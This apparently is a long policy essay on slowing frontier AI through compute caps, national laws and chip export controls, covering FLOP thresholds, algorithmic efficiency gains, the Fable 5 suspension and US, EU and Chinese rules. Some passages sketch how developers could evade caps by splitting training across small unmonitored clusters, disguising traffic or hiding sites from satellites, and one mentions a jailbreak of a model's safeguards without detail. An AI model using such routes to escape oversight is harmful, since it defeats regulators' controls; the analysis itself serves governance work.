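A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5.6 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. A model half the size trained on twice as much text needs the same total.

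Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the compute used. A model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 30 billion at a time takes no more compute per token than a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters.

The rule must also define an operation, because chips work faster at lower precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve the official total by switching to 8-bit numbers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which leaves it unclear how to count a run at lower precision.

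### MIRI's limits

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a developer needs no permission for a training run below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring. Runs above 10^24 are illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medicine. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. This limit is meant to stop people from making those models much more capable, since anyone can already download many of them.

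The next table compares these limits with others and with some models from 2025. The times are for H100s that each run at 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about half their top speed at 16-bit precision.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti's draft: regulation starts | 1.4 days | 3 minutes |
| 10^22 | MIRI: monitoring starts | 2 weeks | 33 minutes |
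| 10^23 | MIRI: most further training of an older model | 5 months | 6 hours |
| 10^24 | MIRI and Miotti's draft: prohibition starts | 4 years | 2.3 days |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 years | 7 days |
| 5 × 10^24 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 40 years | 23 days |

MIRI's prohibition would start at 10^24 FLOP, well below the size of current frontier runs. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, and Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could do that much computation in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous because better algorithms could make smaller runs dangerous too.

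They reinforce it with a limit on hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the total for 16 H100s), would have to be in a monitored site. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together or have fast enough links between them. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would be over the limit if they were in the same building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rule by accident.

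Sixteen H100s running at 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second each would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed. Either way, few people would spend years secretly training a model that was already out of date. The limit on retraining older models is weaker, because sixteen chips outside any monitored site could reach 10^23 FLOP in five months, or about ten weeks at 8-bit precision.

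### How better algorithms erode a limit

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a hundred times MIRI's limit. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of a each year, it will come within the limit after

t = ln(100)/ln(a) years

The last column of this table shows when 16 H100s could train a model with the same capability in a year, using at most about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

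| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 12.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate in their plan. That rate comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which looked only at pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models.

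Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability about sixfold each year. They first measured how much capability developers gain from extra compute alone by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share the same data and methods. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 on their scale. They then found that better methods were raising the frontier by 0.297 a year on top of the effect of compute. Together, these figures imply a yearly reduction in compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimates based on each family alone are 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold.

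The 60-fold rate is the top of the 16- to 60-fold range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and tracks the most efficient models at each date. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up, in which developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. Critics of the MIRI estimate say that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models use more compute at inference, which makes their training look more efficient than it was.

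Catch-up is the right measure for a cap on training, because the danger is that a known capability will come to need little compute. But developers who catch up can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's outputs. A ban that worked would leave them no new leader to learn from, so 60-fold is probably too high a forecast for the years after a ban, though it may be a reasonable worst case for the years before one.

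At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same. That figure excludes gains from better data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be improvement in data. If so, a government that restricted research on algorithms but let companies keep improving their data would barely slow the erosion of its limit.

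Progress may also be much less smooth than a yearly rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depend on scale. Over ten years they may have been as little as 20-fold for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. A cap that confines people to small runs might therefore limit how much they benefit from new methods. But the cap could also seem safe for years and then fail when somebody found a successor to the transformer.

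Capping the largest training runs at their present size would slow progress but not stop it. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 a year on their scale, and they estimate that better methods would still add about 0.3 a year if compute were held fixed. By those figures, a cap would cut the pace by a little under half. Their estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the cut could be anywhere from about a tenth to about four-fifths.

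### Capable models from small training runs

Developers can also make up for a small training run by using more compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass. It might take only 10^24 FLOP if the model produces many attempts or long chains of reasoning for each question. The paper finds that existing legal thresholds count only training compute.

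The developer still has to pay for the extra inference every time somebody uses the model, so MIRI's hardware limit has some effect even where its training limit fails. Barnett notes that a dangerous result that takes a great deal of inference may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including inference in the official measure of a model. That is hard to do in advance, because the total depends on how people later use the model. Regulators could more easily test each model with a generous allowance of inference and regulate it according to its best result.

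Much of the recent gain from inference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The estimate of 6 operations per parameter for each token covers only the text that a model learns from. Writing the attempts takes about 2 more operations per parameter for each token, and developers may discard most of what the model writes. Drafters therefore have to specify whether discarded attempts count toward the limit, or developers will leave them out. Reinforcement learning also needs fewer exchanges of parameter updates between machines, which makes it easier to spread over distant sites.

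Under MIRI's hardware limit, the obvious way to cheat is to split the work among clusters small enough to go unmonitored. A hundred separate groups of 16 chips could in theory do 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, but in practice they would take longer because they would have to exchange data over slow connections. The memory limit is partly meant to prevent this kind of cheating, since a site with little memory can't easily work on a very large model. If that isn't enough, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies to find the sites. A lower limit would cover many more owners, and a competent cheat might be able to disguise the traffic.

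Distillation raises a different problem, because the new model's own training run can be small even though its abilities come from a much larger model. A government could count the compute used to train the original model toward the new model's total, but inspectors would then have to prove where the training data came from.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, which MIRI's rule on older models would permit. The rule would therefore stop major upgrades but allow ordinary fine-tuning, some of which could be dangerous.

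### Lowering the limit and combining the tests

Nearly everyone who proposes a compute limit expects to lower it. Under Miotti's draft, governments would meet at least once a year to review the limit, because dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change it immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the US and China both agreed to keep it.

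In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest using a broad set of capability tests to adjust the compute limit. Whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed, an expert panel could lower the limit to match. The researchers don't trust the tests as the main trigger for a pause, since a test can miss an unknown danger.

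A limit also needs a margin for the time between reviews. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and governments meet once a year, they should set the limit at no more than a sixth of the level they consider dangerous, so that it is still low enough when they next meet. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^20 within two years to block the same capabilities. That is far below the size at which MIRI would start monitoring, and 16 H100s could complete a training run that small in about ten hours.

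Governments can't keep lowering the limit forever, because small sites are hard to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that the search for hidden chips would fail before any other part of enforcement. Satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site with about 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit in 23 days, so enforcing even that limit depends on finding sites that satellites may miss.

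Combining several tests would reduce reliance on any one number. MIRI's draft already partly does this by letting inspectors stop an approved run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the model shows worrying abilities during training. A government could also require permission for any run that continues training a model already above the limit or learns from such a model's outputs, however little compute the run uses. Evidence that a company's AI was doing much of the company's research could trigger a lower limit for everyone, since efficiency would probably start to improve faster.

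These limits work better if efficiency improves slowly. Barnett concludes that governments would probably also need some restrictions on AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

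## National laws that could slow or stop development

Almost no official anywhere has the legal power to enforce a cap on training runs. The EU, China, three American states and the Trump administration have adopted rules for advanced AI. Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model, or require it to write documents about one. A company that obeys all of them can still train as large a model as it can afford.

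### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Training | Internal use | Release | Likely effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Only if developers must report before a run | Only if the law covers unreleased models | Yes | Very small |
| Audit | Possible | Possible | Yes | Small, unless a bad result stops work |
| Review before release | No | No | Yes | Later releases, little delay to research |
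| Licence before training | Yes | Yes, because nobody can use a model that nobody trained | Yes, for the same reason | Potentially large |
| Stop order | If the order covers it | If the order covers it | Yes | Total while it lasts |
| Refusal of power or building permits | Future runs only | Future capacity only | Fewer chips to serve users | Slow to start, then lasting |

Reporting requirements do little by themselves to slow development, but officials can't use stronger powers on a training run they don't know about. In October 2023, the Biden administration ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Developers didn't have to wait for permission, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An audit goes further because an outsider checks what the company has reported, but it slows development only if the company must fix the problems the auditor finds before continuing.

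A review before release delays each model by the length of the review. The delays don't add up, because the developer trains the next model while officials examine the last one. With 30-day reviews, the tenth model is still released only 30 days late.

Requiring a licence before each training run can delay development much more if the developer must finish one run before applying for the next. Suppose a company starts a frontier run every six months and each licence takes three months. If it must wait until a run ends to apply, it will start a run every nine months, and the pace will fall by a third. If it can apply during the previous run, licensing will delay it only once, by three months. A legislature that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to forbid developers from applying during a run.

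A stop order lets developers proceed until an official objects. Harmless projects avoid paperwork, but the order works only if the official learns of a dangerous project in time. Officials can refuse permits without knowing what a company is training, and this can stop the training because chips can't run without electricity. Refusing permits is also the least selective of these powers, because a data centre for frontier training looks much like one for video streaming.

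### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) gives officials more power over frontier models than any American law. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a run will pass it, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also argue to the Commission that its model is an exception.

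Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Act's preamble also mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally. A company in California could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it to do AI research and have few or no obligations to the Commission, as long as it never offered the model in Europe. However, the preamble's exemption doesn't cover internal work that is essential to a product sold to others, and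 the Commission might argue that this includes using a model to build the company's commercial models.

The European Commission's main leverage over large developers is that most of them want European customers. It could require them to change how they test and secure a model before it lets them sell it in Europe. A developer that skipped Europe, or released there a few months late, would lose revenue without delaying its research.

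### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which would take a hundred thousand H100s about 23 days. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report on a new model's risks when they release it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

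The large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. This is one of the few binding provisions anywhere that cover models a company has not released. But no California official can order a company to stop because of the risks it reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the duties to publish, report and follow the plan.

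New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

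Two other Californian measures from 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check developers' work. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, with developers receiving some legal protection in return. AB 1405 began as a register of AI auditors. Neither proposal restricts training, though good auditors would make a future limit easier to enforce.

These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told other agencies to withhold some federal money from states with laws they considered onerous. By May 2026, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the task force existed but several other parts of the plan had stalled.

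### China

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. The measures mainly regulate what chatbots tell people. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

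Reviewing releases does not seem to slow development much, judging by China, the best available test case. DeepSeek built a model that rivalled the best American ones while these measures were in force. China's shortage of chips explains how far behind its companies are much better than the reviews do.

### Congress before and after the midterms

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require the most advanced developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable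 risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or AI acting without meaningful human oversight.

In return, the draft would stop states for three years from regulating how developers build models. The sponsors later split it up, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

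A second bill from the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican (Yona, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The sponsors cited a breach involving OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill would give the US a true stop order, but officials could use it only after the damage had occurred.

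The Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes much activity since then but no new restrictions on developers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system goes wrong. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

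The most important change may be to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is rewriting and might pursue without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. It would also require developers to disclose and submit to audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This federal rule would apply to work inside a company before any release, but Congress would have to add a power to intervene for the disclosures to slow development.

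### The order on review before release

In May 2026 the Trump administration considered a rule requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to US drug approval. The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a three-step process. Officials first develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Finally, the developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars the use of any part of this process to require a licence or clearance for developing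 or releasing models.

Trump's AI order creates a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier models before release, while an earlier version allowed up to 90 days. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the White House cancelled a signing in May because Trump worried that the order would damage the American lead over China. Officials can't block a launch whatever they find, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

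So the order doesn't necessarily delay even a release by 30 days, because a developer can hand over a model that it was going to spend a month preparing for launch anyway. The order could still matter indirectly, because officials who see a dangerous model early have time to use some other power. Officials used another power ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

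On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody within hours.

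This was the first known case of the US using export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Officials used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

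Lawyers disagree about whether the government had the authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter applied to all foreigners but relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. A deeper problem is that when a foreigner inside the US uses American technology, the law treats that as an export only if the company has "released" the technology to that person, and people who type questions into Fable see its answers but never its weights.

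The government could reply that a foreign company can use such answers for distillation. The essay's counterargument is that skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing the running version with a foreigner in the US as an export. Rozenshtein finds the government's theory plausible on its face but doubts that remote use counts as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members didn't think the law already covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

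Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and the two sides also disagreed about how dangerous it was. David Sacks said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

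Anthropic had an interest in arguing this, but it is probably right about the standard. The government also lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, even though officials had treated the matter as an emergency. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had promised, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

The suspension is the strongest action the US government has taken against a frontier model, but it probably slowed AI development very little. It took a finished product away from customers but did not forbid American citizens at Anthropic to train the next model or to use the suspended ones for research.

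The ban on foreign employees could have had a larger effect. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting rule of this kind would keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and would make it very hard for American companies to recruit abroad. Because so many top AI researchers come from other countries, such a rule might slow American development more than any law yet passed. It would drive researchers away, and some would end up working for rivals.

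### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

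The accord's terms cover more than the laws do, because they apply to training as well as release, but the government can't enforce them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that its backers call it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and no testing method. Companies will meet to agree on standards, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

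A conscientious board committee could halt a training run after a bad audit, but it would answer to shareholders, who would lose money if a competitor overtook the company during the halt.

### Electricity and building permits

Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause like this can hold back future training runs without a law about AI. A 2025 state law, SB 6, already requires new users of 75 megawatts or more (enough for roughly 50,000 H100s with their servers and cooling) to pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection, and it lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

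A pause in one state would delay the growth of national AI capacity by much less than the length of the pause. Suppose that American capacity would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year (the recent world rate), that Texas would have received a fifth of the new capacity, and that every affected project waited. After a year's pause in Texas, the country would have 2.28 times its original capacity instead of 2.6 times, a gap it would close in about seven weeks at the usual rate of growth. In reality, many developers would build in another state or generate their own power, so the delay would be shorter.

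If a whole country refused permits for new data centres, capacity would stop growing once builders had finished the sites that already had permits, though companies could still replace old chips with better ones that use the same power. Training would continue in existing data centres. Refusing permits is therefore a poor way to stop a dangerous training run that is about to start, but a better way to limit how large runs can become in two or three years.

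Public pressure may lead to laws that restrict permits for data centres. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and expect states to act faster than Congress. Voters who dislike data centres are often worried about their electricity bills, and a permit law written for that reason could block a hospital's computers as well as a frontier developer's.

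### Does existing law already delay AGI?

The EU, the United States and China all have rules that restrict AI, but the powers described here were not designed to stop a company from training a model in its own country, on chips it already owns, with staff who are citizens. The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market but can't forbid a company to train one in Texas. California's attorney general can sue over a missing or false report. Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from the public, and American export officials can cut off foreigners' access to American technology.

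Anthropic chose to postpone a frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, that is a longer delay than all these laws together have caused.

Compliance still costs money and takes time. If a developer needed 40 people for its reports, tests and audits, at $500,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. The expense would be minor for the larger company, but the work could distract a few senior researchers whose time is worth more than their salaries.

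The fines are too small to make a company stop. At $34,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion, or about $2.3 million a day over a four-year life. A developer that left them idle to avoid one fine of $1 million a day would lose more than it saved, even before counting losses to competitors. Using the chips for something else would narrow the gap. The largest EU fines are more serious. A €600 million fine would cost as much as leaving those chips idle for more than eight months, but the Commission can impose it only for breaking duties that mostly concern models on the market.

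A limit on release has a less obvious effect on research, and in the short run could even speed it up. OpenAI uses about half of its chips to serve users. If a ban on its newest model freed a fifth of those chips and OpenAI moved them to research, its research would get 20% more compute. But outside researchers would have no chance to find the new model's faults.

A long ban on releasing new models might slow the whole industry. A developer pays for its next data centre with revenue from its current models and money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. If it couldn't sell its best model for two years, it would struggle to raise the billions needed for the next one. A short review would do the leading company almost no harm, partly because release limits also slow competitors that learn by distillation, which requires querying the leader's model. Nobody has tried a long ban, so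 the size of its effect is a guess.

A government that wants to slow research has to directly regulate how companies use their own models internally. Amodei's proposal would do this by requiring a company to wait before using a new model for AI research. The delays from this wait would add up, unlike those from a review before release.

### Three objections

Opponents of licensing say that large companies would end up writing the rules. There is already some evidence for this. The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review with developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in early August. The government kept the resulting framework private. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, and they can't comply with rules they aren't allowed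 to read.

Lawmakers try to protect small companies by exempting those below a certain revenue, as California does from its heaviest duties. Such exemptions work for reporting rules but not for a ban on dangerous training runs, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company trains it. The fairest arrangement is probably to apply the ban to everyone above a compute limit and have the government pay for the inspections.

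Companies might also move. Leaving California or Texas is fairly easy, which is one reason state laws are a weak way to slow development. Moving doesn't exempt a company from the EU's rules, which apply to developers with European customers wherever they are based. Leaving the US would be hardest, because most of the world's AI compute is there and American officials can block the export of the chips a developer would need abroad. But an American law doesn't slow a Chinese developer that was never in the US, and only an agreement with China would.

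The most serious objection is that officials would misuse a power to license or stop AI. When the Fable letter arrived, Anthropic was already in court fighting the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. The order may have been an honest response to a security problem, but nobody outside the government could tell, because the letter gave no details of the threat and set no standard for Anthropic to meet.

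Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write a framework with clear standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But a careful process is slow, and a stop order may be needed within hours. Congress could let officials act immediately but make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless they published their reasons and a court agreed to extend it. Under that rule, the Fable order would have expired four days earlier than it did unless the government had met both conditions.

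## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Governments have restricted access to AI chips mainly through export controls. The US imposed them on China in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. American officials designed these controls to hold back China, so they do not keep chips from the companies closest to AGI, which are American.

### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive goods, which includes advanced chips (code 3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090). A company must apply for a licence to send a listed item to a restricted country. Officials may judge each case on its merits or start from a "presumption of denial", under which they nearly always refuse. The rules also cover re-exports, in which a foreign buyer sends the item on to another country, and some transfers between owners in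 the same country.

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000 (1,000 × 16). It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each has half as many bits, so the TPP stays the same.

The US also claims authority over many goods made abroad. Its foreign direct product rules can require an American licence for a foreign-made chip if the factory used American technology or machines to make it. TSMC depends on American equipment, so the rules can stop it from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer, even if the customer designed the chip in China. A foreign company that breaks the rules may lose access to American technology.

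### From the first controls to the November rule

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). At first, a chip needed a licence only if it was very fast and had very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls.

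In December 2024 the US extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. It also claimed authority over more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and damaging its efforts to build its own chip industry.

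The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have rationed chips around the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could have bought without limit, while 23 countries under arms embargoes, including China, would have faced a presumption of denial. Most others would have received a default allocation of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s, which they could have doubled by making security commitments to the US. The rule was the closest the US has come to a system that could cap each country's compute, but it put no cap on the US.

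The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. It also blocked and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed but faster memory. It is valuable because it is good at inference (Phenomenal World, 2025), so a limit on computing speed alone will miss chips like this.

In December 2025 Trump approved licences for certain more powerful chips, and Nvidia has since shipped limited numbers of its H200 to China. Members of Congress responded in March 2026 with the Chip Security Act, which would put tracking technology in exported chips, according to the newsletter AI Central. In June, officials hurriedly closed a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, an interview with the former US official Chris McGuire, points to another gap in the rules for foundries, the factories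 that make chips for other companies.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on 16 November to stop this, and it took effect three days later.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work, and that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. If the operator won't say who its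 customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need licences, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report monthly. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also tightens the checks that foundries must make on chip designers. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights.

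The rule still permits quite large training runs. 750 H100s, each running at 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's proposed ban begins. A company might also rent that many at each of several unconnected sites. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how often it refuses them. BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

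### Lithography machines and rare earths

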